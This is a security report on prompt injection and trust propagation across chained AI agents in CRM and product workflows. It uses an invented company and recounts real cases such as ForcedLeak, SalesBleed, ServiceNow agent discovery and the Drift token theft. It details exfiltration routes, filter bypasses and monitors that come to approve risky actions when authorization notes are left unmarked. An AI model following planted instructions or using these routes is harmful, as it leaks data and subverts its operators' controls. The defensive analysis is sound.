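# Security risks when AI agents rely on other agents' outputs in product-management and go-to-market workflows

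## What it means for one agent to rely on another's output

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools in pursuit of a task. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also read a customer record, send an email or change a line of code. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds memory between turns and multi-step planning to the definition. Companies now link agents in chains, where downstream agents use the output of upstream agents as input.

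A handoff is any point where one agent's output becomes another's input. Some handoffs are direct messages, but many are less visible, such as a field in a shared database, a ticket, a comment on a document, or a stored note that a different agent reads a week later. The receiving agent often sees only that text and not the material behind it, which can cause errors even without an attacker. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites an analysis that attributed a large share of multi-agent failures to information lost or misread between agents. An attacker makes this worse, because someone who gets text into one agent may influence downstream agents they have no access to.

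### Automated sales and product work in 2026

Go-to-market work (finding, ranking, contacting and keeping customers) already runs partly on linked agents. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, the database of leads, accounts and deals that sales and marketing teams share. Its *Agentforce Sales* announcement lists separate agents for prospecting, following up on leads and booking meetings, updating deal records, and producing quotes. A seller can assign prospects to the engagement agent, which takes over the follow-up.

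Salesforce's Prospecting Agent shows how one link works. ZoomInfo (2026), which sells data about businesses and their staff, announced in June that the agent was generally available and used ZoomInfo's data. The seller first describes the ideal customer in ordinary language, separating hard requirements such as company size from preferences such as recent funding. The agent combines ZoomInfo's data with the seller's CRM history, ranks the accounts, picks a contact at each and drafts an email. According to Salesforce's *Prospecting Agent* product page, it also reads call recordings and past emails. Every row in the resulting queue gives reasons for the choice and, according to ZoomInfo's setup guide, a source for each signal. The seller then edits the draft and sends it.

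The performance figures come from the companies themselves. ZoomInfo reports that Perk, an early customer, generated 60% of its outbound pipeline (potential deals that start with its own sales outreach) with the agent in the first two weeks. Salesforce quotes a Perk executive who applies the 60% only to the pipeline that Perk's sales development staff generate in North America. Neither company gives a baseline. ZoomInfo also claims that the agent can only present information it can trace to a verified data point. Even if that is true, a salesperson can use a citation to see where a signal came from, but the signal may still be false.

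Salesforce promises sellers final approval over every agent action, but *Sales Cloud product releases* describes a looser arrangement in which someone reviews the email and the agent then sends it, answers the prospect's questions and books meetings. The same page describes Momentum, a feature due later in the quarter, which extracts competitor mentions and next steps from calls and emails and writes them into CRM fields in the background. Salesforce presents those fields as data for other agents to use. A customer's spoken remark can therefore become a database field, and then another agent's input, without a salesperson having looked at it. Researchers have already used planted text to attack Agentforce agents.

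On the product side, where the work is deciding what to build, the clearest published examples come from research. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point to ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents with specialised software development roles pass documents to one another. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses a shorter chain as its running example, in which a coding agent receives a bug report and fixes whatever the report describes.

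### An example company

Tarnfield, an invented company, sells staff-scheduling software to hotels and runs nine agents. Lead intake feeds enrichment, enrichment feeds scoring, and scoring feeds both outreach and reporting. Reporting feeds feedback analysis, which feeds requirements, then ticket filing, then coding.

| Agent | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Lead intake | Web forms and emails from would-be customers | Creates a lead record in the CRM |
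| Enrichment | The lead record, company websites, purchased data | Adds company size, contacts and a short profile |
| Scoring | The enriched record | Writes an estimated deal value and a priority |
| Outreach | The score and profile, replies from prospects | Sends emails and quotes prices |
| Reporting | Scores and notes on all leads | Writes a weekly summary of who is buying and what they ask for |
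| Feedback analysis | The weekly summary, support tickets | Ranks requests and complaints |
| Requirements | The ranked requests | Writes specifications for product changes |
| Ticket filing | The specifications | Opens tickets for engineering |
| Coding | The tickets, the existing code | Changes the product's code |

Suppose a hotel manager writes on the web form that she would buy the software if it exported rosters to her payroll system. Her remark goes into the lead record and then appears in the weekly summary as a reason deals stall. The requirements agent turns it into a specification, and the coding agent builds the export. The coding agent is seven handoffs away from the form and never reads it. The agents are working as intended, since Tarnfield bought them to do this.

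This reliance is also a case of transitive trust. If agent C uses what agent B wrote, and B took it from agent A, then C relies on A without having checked A. Removing the reliance would remove most of the benefit, since a coding agent that reinvestigated every customer request would repeat the other agents' work. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes a trade-off in which more trust between agents improves task success but also increases over-exposure and the drift of agents beyond what anyone authorised.

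### Claims, instructions and authority

A handoff can carry a claim (this lead is worth $80,000), an instruction (contact this lead today) or authority (a credential or an approval). Distinguishing these is useful because a check that works for one may not work for another. For example, a fact-checker can look up the size of a hotel chain without knowing who is allowed to approve a discount.

Attackers can plant false claims. At Tarnfield, a rival could describe a fictitious hotel chain on the web form so that the sales team spends time pursuing it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory system that gives less weight to facts from less trustworthy channels. A false statement about a database migration never changed the system's answer when it came directly from the open web, but it changed the answer every time when it came through a trusted tool that had read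 the attacker's data, because the statement then received the tool's higher trust rating. The attack through the tool failed only when the statement kept the low rating of its original source, which is the idea behind integrity labels.

Old data does similar damage without an attacker. ZoomInfo estimates that business contact data decays at about 70% a year, and argues that an agent working from a stale list produces thousands of wrong messages a day, where a person would make one bad call at a time. ZoomInfo sells fresh data, so its numbers deserve some caution, but the problem is plausible without them. The scoring agent at Tarnfield will put $80,000 on a hotel chain that sold most of its hotels last year if the enrichment agent's source doesn't yet show the sale.

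The characteristic attack involving instructions is prompt injection, in which a model treats text as an instruction although the text's author had no right to instruct it. Direct injection arrives in the user's own turn, while indirect injection arrives in data that the agent reads while working, and the attacker may never have had access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in his CV addressed to the model that a recruiter uses to score CVs. Tarnfield's equivalent is a support ticket that contains a request meant for the coding agent.

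Legitimate instructions can also stop being binding as agents pass them along. Sun and colleagues built office tasks in which some action had to wait for a condition, such as a security review before sharing a document. A reviewing model identified the condition correctly, a second step wrote the handoff, and a separate executor chose an action from the handoff without seeing the full policy. When the handoff left the matter to another owner, the requirement stopped being binding in 76.7% of cases, and the executor chose the forbidden action in 60.8%. After repeated shortening, the requirement stopped being binding in 97.2% of cases, but the executor chose the forbidden action in only 31.9%. Often the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but treated it as a formality. The researchers designed these handoffs to put pressure on the requirement, so the percentages don't show how often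 this happens in an ordinary office. When they passed the original requirement along unchanged, it remained binding in every case.

Authority is difficult to handle because agents can pass it on in two forms. A credential, such as an access key, lets its holder act regardless of the surrounding text. An approval is often just a sentence, such as "the sales director has approved this discount", which is only another claim to the model that reads it.

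In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) manipulated subagents' authority by varying the identities they displayed to an orchestrator (an agent that delegates work to others). The orchestrator had four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. Swapping the model-family labels without changing the underlying models nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. When another subagent had contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on it 72.0% of the time on average. However, a subagent's authority persisted despite a contradiction in only 760 of the 27,826 runs.

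Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that careless wording can lead monitoring models, whose job is to approve or refuse actions, to trust authorisation they shouldn't. Hu gave the monitors 40 risky requests with a note that the action was authorised. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of them when the note was marked as unverified and 60% when the mark was removed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 6% to 98.5%. Hu then ran the marked notes through an ordinary summariser and a memory compressor, with no attacker involved, and three monitors approved between 57% and 81% of the risky requests. Most of the monitors were small models, and a few approved nearly everything whether or not they saw the mark. Keeping the mark made the monitors more cautious but no better at telling good requests from bad, and one refused every legitimate request in the set.

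### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

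Every component had followed its rules. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Such a program is called a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority induces the program to use it for them.

Tarnfield's coding agent fits the description closely. The company had good reason to give it permission to change the product, but the agent works from tickets that originate with strangers. Anyone who influences a ticket's content can therefore use the agent's permission to change the product.

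Hardy's remedy was for the user to give the compiler a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so that the compiler could never apply its own rights to the user's file by mistake. David C doubts that anything similar can work for a language model and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" whose risk a company can reduce but not remove.

### Why the model has no reliable boundary

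Hardy's compiler could tell a file name from its own program code, but a language model receives the developer's prompt and the outside data as one sequence. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt, d is the data, and ‖ means that the application joins the two end to end. The model then predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the whole sequence so far, with no step that checks who wrote which part.

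Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into a form field and the database ran it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's input arrives. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this solution does not carry over to prompt injection, because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser separate commands from data and ordinary language has no such grammar.

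Developers can mark outside text with delimiters or labels and train models to respect the marks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such marks as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for indirect prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Anyone can submit a public web form as often as they like, so I'd use the hundred-attempt figure for that case.

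Whether a complete fix is possible is disputed. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separation as an open research problem. According to both papers, current models can be expected to fail some of the time, so someone securing a chain of agents today doesn't need to resolve the dispute.

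### How a summary hides its author

An intermediate agent makes all this harder to see. When the reporting agent at Tarnfield condenses two hundred lead records into a page, a sentence that a stranger typed becomes part of Tarnfield's own weekly summary. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how later components can still read the claim but can no longer determine whether it began as outside data, someone's preference, a model's inference or company policy.

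Shared storage has the same effect. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) models a reporting chain of three agents that share one document store. The store doesn't record where documents came from, which the paper describes as the default in three common agent frameworks. The agents also write their own output back into the store. A planted rule can therefore reappear as the company's own material, and the logs later look as if the model misbehaved on its own.

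Whether an agent can tell who said what in another agent's output depends partly on how engineers build the handoff. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined how nine coding tools summarise long sessions. In the five that first turned the conversation into plain text, an attacker's text could pass into the summary as the user's own approval 87–100% of the time. In the four that kept the sender in a separate field, the text often survived too, but as something a document had contained, never as the user's approval.

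A reviewer further down the chain is a weak remedy if it sees only the summary. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a chain in which a researcher agent summarised a document containing a forged approval, and a validator agent judged the summary without knowing its source. The validator blocked every unsafe action, but it also blocked 59.3% of the legitimate tasks. In a second test, the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals, and an executor with no check of its own carried out every unsafe action. The design guaranteed that result, so it doesn't measure how easily a model is deceived, but it does show that an executor has no protection when its only safeguard is the agent before it and that agent is compromised.

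### Why these workflows are exposed

Tarnfield cannot keep strangers' text out of lead intake or feedback analysis, because these workflows exist to process it. If the lead form accepted only known senders, it would bring in no new customers. Many companies could keep such text away from an internal agent that, say, reconciles invoices.

The actions at the end of the chain matter as much as the inputs at the start. Outreach agents send emails and quote prices in the company's name, several agents write to records that others will read, and coding agents change the software every customer runs. Narisetty and colleagues count other agents' earlier output as untrusted, along with web pages and emails. They locate the damage in agents' actions, since leaking a record or deleting a row does harm that a bad sentence in a chat window does not.

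David C relays the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Text from the web form reaches all nine Tarnfield agents, either directly or through other agents, so applying the rule literally would leave them with the privileges of an anonymous website visitor, and the coding agent could not change any code.

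## Mapping where outside text enters a chain and what it can reach

Tarnfield has to decide agent by agent how much each may do. That depends on whose text the agent reads, including text that arrives through other agents. A security team can work this out by mapping the chain:

1. List every agent, the tools it can call, the stores it reads and writes, and the account it acts under.
2. Draw an arrow for every handoff, from the agent that writes to the agent that reads. Draw shared stores as well, with an arrow in from each writer and an arrow out to each reader.
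3. Mark each point where someone outside the company can write text that an agent will read.
4. Mark the actions that would do harm if an outsider chose them.
5. Starting from each entry point, follow the arrows and write down every agent and marked action they lead to.

### Listing agents, accounts and actions

Many companies struggle to keep a complete list of their agents. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software and tools for overseeing agents, surveyed more than 3,700 security leaders in 2026. Only 57% said they had a full and accurate record of their agents in production, and 29% had found unregistered agents running, yet 76% said they kept a complete map of what every agent could access. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% claimed to have a complete access map without having a full and accurate record of their agents.

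An agent platform's configuration is a better starting point than an architecture diagram, which may show only the planned design. ServiceNow's settings guide, *Now Assist AI agents reference*, names the database tables that hold each agent's tools and team, the triggers that start workflows, and the places from which someone can invoke an agent. Another table logs the tools that agents have run, though its records become unavailable after 13 months. A company with agents on several platforms has to inventory each one, and a handoff between two platforms may appear in neither inventory.

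An agent can do only what its tools support and its account permits. Suppose Tarnfield's outreach agent has a tool for updating CRM records. If its account can edit only contact notes, an attacker who steers the agent can damage only those notes. If the agent uses the sales director's account, the attacker can use the same tool to change the price on any deal.

The obvious actions to mark at Tarnfield are sending emails, quoting prices and changing code. A less obvious one is writing to a record that an outsider can read, since an agent can leak confidential data by copying it into a customer's support ticket.

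The map should include arrows for replies as well as requests. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sorts 14 ways of attacking a six-agent system by the route the attacker's text takes. Half use messages between agents or manipulate the orchestrator. In one scenario, a compliance agent reads a poisoned tool response and returns an approval to the orchestrator, which forwards it without checking. A map with an arrow from the orchestrator to the compliance agent but none back would miss this route.

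### Computing reach at Tarnfield

The reach of an entry point consists of a list of agents and their marked actions. The list starts with the agent that reads the outside text first. Every agent that reads something written by an agent on the list is then added, and this repeats until there are no more to add. Loops don't cause problems because each agent joins the list only once. In graph theory, these agents are the nodes reachable from the entry point along a directed path.

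Here are the results for Tarnfield, assuming that its product includes some open-source code:

| Entry point | First agent to read it | Other agents in reach | Most serious action in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web forms and emails from would-be customers | Lead intake | All 8 | Changing code |
| Company websites and purchased data | Enrichment | 7 (all except lead intake) | Changing code |
| Replies from prospects | Outreach | None | Quoting prices |
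| Support tickets | Feedback analysis | 3 (requirements, ticket filing, coding) | Changing code |
| Open-source code in the product | Coding | None | Changing code |

The number of agents that outside text reaches is a poor measure of its danger. Text in a lead form reaches all nine agents and open-source code reaches only one, but either could lead to a harmful change in the product.

Reach is deliberately pessimistic because it includes every action that planted text could affect, even though a model along the way may ignore the text or leave it out of a summary. The probability of that needs a separate estimate. When assessing an entry point, a security team can safely ignore actions outside its reach, but only if the map is complete, because one missing arrow can make an exposed action look safe.

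### Passing numbers instead of text

Suppose Tarnfield has reporting send feedback analysis a fixed table of numbers instead of the written summary. The table has a row for each of twenty product features, with columns for the number of leads who asked for the feature and those leads' total estimated value. Tarnfield's developers choose the row names, and ordinary code rejects any cell that isn't a number.

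Instructions planted in lead text now reach four other agents: enrichment, scoring, outreach and reporting. They cannot reach feedback analysis or any agent after it, because the table can't hold a sentence. This protection disappears if someone adds a column for comments, or if feedback analysis can open the lead records behind the numbers. It also doesn't cover support tickets, which feedback analysis still reads directly.

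The numbers can still be false. A rival could submit forty forms from invented hotels that all ask for the same feature, and the table would correctly count forty requests. Or planted text could steer the reporting agent, which still reads lead text, into writing 400 instead of 4. In both cases feedback analysis ranks the feature too high, and the coding agent may build something no customer wants.

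Tarnfield therefore needs to compute reach separately for instructions and false claims. With the numeric table in place, an instruction in a lead form reaches four other agents, but a false claim still reaches all eight. The attacker loses much of his control, since he can push one of twenty features up the ranking but cannot tell the coding agent to add a back door. Ordinary code could also reject a count of 400 in a week with only 200 leads, though it would be less likely to catch forty plausible fake forms.

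### Handoffs that diagrams leave out

Shared CRM fields are easy to miss because no agent sends anything to another. In the table above, prospects' replies stop at outreach. But suppose outreach saves a summary of each reply as a note on the lead record for sales staff to see. Reporting reads the notes on all leads. With the original written summary, a reply would then reach five other agents, including coding. If the CRM also reruns enrichment whenever a record changes, the reply would reach enrichment and scoring too, and lead intake would be the only agent it doesn't reach.

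When Salesforce disconnected Salesloft, which sells software that automates sales outreach, during a 2025 security incident, the outage showed how many such connections a sales system can have. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, changes to leads, contacts, accounts and opportunities no longer passed between the systems in either direction. Scheduled imports stopped, as did automation rules that depended on changes to Salesforce fields. Several Salesloft agents, including those that research accounts and personalise emails, kept working from data they had copied earlier, so disconnecting a source doesn't remove the text that downstream agents already hold.

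Many companies automatically copy bug reports from the customer support system into the engineering tracker. If Tarnfield does this, a customer's ticket reaches the coding agent without passing through the feedback analysis, requirements or ticket filing agents. Support tickets could already reach the coding agent, so their reach doesn't change, but checks on those three agents no longer protect it from the copied tickets.

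A security team can find such shortcuts by deleting a checkpoint from the map and recomputing what outside text can reach. For example, if a product manager reviews everything the requirements agent writes, deleting that agent should leave a support ticket with no path to coding. Any path that remains bypasses the review, as the sync does here.

A comment can start an agent as well as carry text to it. An engineer might paste a customer's complaint into a ticket comment, and that comment might start the coding agent. The map should show the trigger and the account the agent then uses, which may differ from the one it uses when a person starts it directly.

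Agent memory connects tasks that look separate. The October 2025 version of ServiceNow's settings reference lists "episodic memory" as on by default. This feature stores memories of past interactions and adds up to five of them to the prompt when someone invokes an agent. Context sharing within a conversation, which uses summaries, is also on by default. Planted text that an agent reads on Monday could therefore influence a task on Friday that involves no outside data. For this reason, the map shows memory as a data store with arrows in and out.

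### Automatic discovery in ServiceNow

Some platforms let agents create new handoffs while they work. In ServiceNow's Now Assist, a feature called agent discovery lets an agent that cannot finish a task alone get help from another agent. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, published tests in which its researcher Aaron Costello used this feature to steal data.

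Three default settings made the attack possible. Both language models that customers could select supported agent discovery. ServiceNow automatically put agents into the same team when a customer deployed them to the same channel, such as the standard chat assistant. It also marked each agent as discoverable when the customer published it. A component called the Orchestrator could then search the team for an agent suited to the task. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators don't realise this component exists.

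Costello deployed several agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. Two were ready-made ServiceNow agents. One read and categorised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets. He then created a user with few privileges, who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket with planted text in the description.

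The attack began when the administrator had the categorising agent process the ticket. That agent followed the planted text and enlisted the record-management agent. Together they read another ticket that the low-privileged user had no permission to open, and copied its contents into that user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role, and to email data out of systems that could send email.

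ServiceNow's permission rules didn't stop the copying because the agents ran with the administrator's rights. As with Hardy's compiler, the system checked whether the administrator could open the ticket, but nothing checked who had asked for it. The restricted channel increased the risk, even though it looks like a precaution, because anyone who started the agents would give them an administrator's rights.

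ServiceNow's current documentation addresses this confusion. *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains that access control lists (ACLs) determine who may start an agent but don't affect what it does afterwards. According to *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an agent runs by default as the logged-in user who invoked it. Customers can narrow its rights with role masking, which limits the agent to roles that the user holds and the agent's own list permits. If the workflow also has a mask, the agent keeps only those roles that the workflow permits too.

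A mask could have stopped the agents from making someone an administrator, but it might not have stopped the ticket from being copied, because reading and updating tickets was the record-management agent's normal job.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that ServiceNow then updated its documentation to state the risks more clearly. AdExchanger's early 2026 article *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* adds that ServiceNow emailed customers about the risk and left discovery on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to turn discovery on themselves. ServiceNow's position is partly reasonable, since customers control all the settings involved and the attack works only if the agents' tools run without human approval. However, few customers will change a setting that controls a handoff they don't know about.

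The evidence comes from AppOmni, which sells a product for detecting such attacks and doesn't report how often this one succeeded. Costello also chose the configuration himself. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, classes the finding as risk research rather than an incident. The tests show that the route exists, so it belongs on the map, but they don't show how often attackers use it.

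If agents can recruit one another, the map needs an arrow in each direction between every pair of agents in a team. For Tarnfield's nine agents, that is 9 × 8 = 72 arrows, compared with eight in the original design. Text from any entry point can then reach every agent, so a support ticket could reach outreach, which sends emails outside the company. The numeric table would no longer keep lead text from the coding agent, because lead intake could recruit the coding agent directly. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* shows where to find each agent's "Discoverable" switch, and the list of team members shows which agents to connect on the map. Splitting agents into smaller teams removes many of the arrows.

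ServiceNow has since announced a further control, which gives each agent a signed credential with permissions that narrow as agents delegate work. Other systems can verify the credential at every step of a workflow (Help Net Security, *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport*, 2026). In Costello's test, a credential that let the record-management agent do its usual job would also have allowed the attack. To stop it, the permissions would have had to narrow to the one ticket the administrator had asked about.

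### Credentials as handoffs: the Salesloft Drift breach

Connected systems also pass each other credentials, commonly OAuth tokens, which let one application use an account in another without the password. Anyone who steals a token can do whatever the application could do with it. Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft's customers put on their websites, held tokens for those customers' Salesforce systems and other services.

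Clari/Salesloft's trust page gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, an attacker got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and downloaded the contents of several repositories. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment on Amazon Web Services and took customers' OAuth tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Google's threat intelligence staff, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 to 18 August the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems, including support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens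 from Drift's email integration to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The attacker in this case used stolen tokens rather than poisoned outputs and didn't need to deceive the chat agent or any other model, so better prompts or a numeric table between agents would have made no difference. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

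Credentials therefore need their own arrows on the map, from each place that stores a credential to each system it opens. The reach calculation works as before, except that for each system it reaches, it must also include any credentials in that system's data. Suppose Tarnfield's data supplier holds a token that can read and change the whole CRM. A thief who steals the token can write false scores without using the web form. If hotel managers have pasted passwords into support tickets and the CRM holds copies of those tickets, the thief can also get into the hotels' own systems.

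A map of credentials also saves time during an incident. Google's first advisory, on 26 August, relayed Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A customer with a list of those tokens could have revoked them all on the first day.

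## How planted text moved through real sales and product tools

Security researchers have sent planted text along several of the routes on Tarnfield's map, in products that companies use every day. Two of the four cases below start with a Salesforce lead form. Another starts with a ticket in Jira, an issue tracker, and ends in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The last involves a public code repository run by Google, where one agent could trigger another.

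| Case | Where the text enters | Handoffs | Authority the attacker borrows | Effect shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (2025) | Public lead form | Form to CRM record, record to sales agent | The agent's access to CRM records | Lead data leaves in the address of an image |
| SalesBleed (2026) | Public lead form | Form to CRM record, record to sales agent, agent to Slack | The agent's access to CRM records and its right to post in Slack | CRM data leaves in image and link addresses; the agent posts an attacker's messages |
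| Jira and Cursor (2025) | Engineering ticket, which may begin as a support email | Email to ticket, ticket to coding agent | The developer's access to code, files and the web | The agent finds secret keys and prepares or completes their transfer |
| Google's repository (2026) | Proposed code change or bug report | Public agent to comment, comment to privileged agent | A bot account's standing as a trusted collaborator | The privileged agent runs on the attacker's instructions |

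AppOmni's ServiceNow test belongs with these cases, but the Drift breach doesn't, since it involved no planted text.

### ForcedLeak: a lead form and an expired domain

The start-up Noma Security found this flaw and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). The flaw affected companies that used Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, with the Web-to-Lead feature switched on. Web-to-Lead stores what a visitor types into a form on a company's website as a lead record in the CRM. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives an initial severity score of 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's usual scale, and a later one of 9.4.

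An attacker fills in a Salesforce lead form and puts instructions in one of its fields. Salesforce stores the entry like any other lead, and the instructions have no effect until an employee asks the AI agent about that lead. The agent then reads them along with the employee's question. *ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025) summarises a version in which the instructions make the agent collect the leads' email addresses and end its answer with an image whose web address contains them. When the employee's browser displays the answer, it requests the image and so sends the email addresses to the server named in the web address, without the employee clicking anything.

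Salesforce only let its pages load images from a list of trusted domains. One of those domains had expired, so anyone could register it and receive whatever the agent sent there.

Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, calls this a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for an agent that has access to private data, reads strangers' text and has some way to send data out. A typical customer listing its agents' tools would easily overlook the last of these, because an agent that only answers employees' questions doesn't seem able to send data to strangers. At Tarnfield, the scoring agent has no email tool, but if it writes a short explanation of each score and salespeople read it on a page that loads outside images, the page can send data out. The map therefore needs an arrow to the outside world from every page that displays an agent's output.

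According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce took back control of the expired domain and began enforcing a list of Trusted URLs on its agents' output. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* explains that software replaces any address that isn't on the list with a fixed placeholder before the answer reaches the browser, which leaves no image for the browser to request and no link for the employee to click. PromptArmor, another security vendor, considers this a powerful defence, and it is one against the attack that Noma found.

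Noma also advised customers to enforce the Trusted URLs setting, search their existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions or formatting, and screen every field that outsiders can fill in, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. The search matters because fixing the software doesn't remove records planted earlier. Noma presented ForcedLeak as a vulnerability that attackers could have exploited, rather than a theft that had taken place.

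### What the Trusted URLs fix left open

ForcedLeak depended on four conditions:

1. An outsider can write text into a record that the agent will read.
2. The agent treats that text as an instruction.
3. The agent can read data that the outsider cannot.
4. Something the agent produces reaches the outsider.

Removing any one of them stops the theft. Salesforce worked on the fourth, which is understandable because the first two are hard to remove when a lead form feeds an agent, and an agent that can't read the CRM is of little use to a salesperson.

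Relying on the fourth condition is a problem because that condition holds as long as any way out remains. A filter on addresses has to recognise every form of address that any downstream program will act on, including programs that Salesforce didn't write, because an attacker needs only one that the filter misses.

Some attacks don't send data out through a link, so a link filter can't stop them. For example, text in a lead form could make Tarnfield's scoring agent give a worthless lead top priority, or make an agent tell a salesperson to phone the attacker's number.

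### SalesBleed: the same form a year later

In September 2026, Zenity Labs published a set of Agentforce flaws under the name SalesBleed. Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product for monitoring and protecting Agentforce agents, the *Salesforce Agentforce Security Platform*.

The attack began with Web-to-Lead again. In *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian news report on the findings, Antipov (2026) writes that the planted record could sit unnoticed until an employee asked Agentforce to process a new lead. The agent then followed the instructions in the record and looked up other records that the user had permission to access. In Zenity's test setup, the part of Agentforce that handles general CRM work could read the accounts table as well as the leads table, and the researchers had it retrieve company names, deal sizes and email addresses. In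 a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Zenity's report says an attacker could have requested anything the agent's record-search tool could reach, which normally includes contacts.

The attack sent the data out in an image's address, as in ForcedLeak, even though Trusted URLs was now in force. Antipov explains that the check mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences. As a result, the filter let a string through as harmless text, but the browser treated it as an image's address and sent a request to it. In some cases Agentforce showed the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content, although the request carrying the data had already gone out.

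Mismatches like this are hard to eliminate when one program searches text for bad addresses and another determines what to load. It's safer for the display to load only addresses the filter has approved. Any string the filter doesn't recognise then stays on the page as text.

Zenity found that data could also leak through Slack, the workplace chat service. When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack fetches the linked page to build a preview. If the agent's message contained a link to the attacker's server with CRM data in the address, Slack sent the data to that server as soon as the message appeared. Restrictions on what the employee's browser may load wouldn't have prevented this, since Slack made the request.

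The remaining flaw allowed phishing rather than data theft. Agentforce's standard action for replying in a Slack thread could run without asking the user to confirm and without clearly showing who had started it. A stranger could therefore fill in a web form and have the company's own agent post a phishing message in an internal channel, designed to trick readers into giving up passwords or other secrets. Employees who have learned to distrust unexpected emails from outside have much less reason to distrust the company's sales agent in a channel that only colleagues can use.

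Press accounts call SalesBleed a zero-click attack, meaning that nobody has to click a malicious link, but an employee still has to ask the agent to work on the lead. At Tarnfield, no employee has to ask, because lead intake automatically passes every new record to enrichment. A planted record would get there within minutes of someone submitting the form.

Antipov also points out that the record stays in the leads table after the attack, so the planted text can work on any later request about the same lead. An attacker whose text works one time in ten can submit one form and still get ten attempts if ten employees or agents read it.

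Accounts of the repair differ. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Salesforce fully fixed the address filter on 18 August and that this resolved the issues. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a Japanese report, and Antipov both follow Zenity's own timeline, which is more detailed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Zenity reports the flaws to Salesforce |
| 19 August | Zenity confirms the repair to the address filter |
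| 20 August | Zenity confirms that Slack messages now show who started them |
| 21 September | Zenity confirms the last repair, which makes risky Slack actions wait for the user's approval by default |
| 24 September | Zenity publishes |

The one-day difference may only be the time between a repair and its confirmation. The month between August and September matters more, because a customer who read that Salesforce had fixed everything on 18 August would think the Slack route had closed by then. Zenity didn't confirm the full set of repairs until 21 September, sixteen weeks after its first report.

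三村 notes that the flaws have no CVE number, the public identifier used to track vulnerabilities, and that no public document confirms a real attack using them. The same report describes Trusted URLs as one layer of defence that does not itself prevent prompt injection. The 2026 repairs do not prevent it either. They close two routes for data to leave and add a confirmation step, but a stranger's text still reaches the agent through the form.

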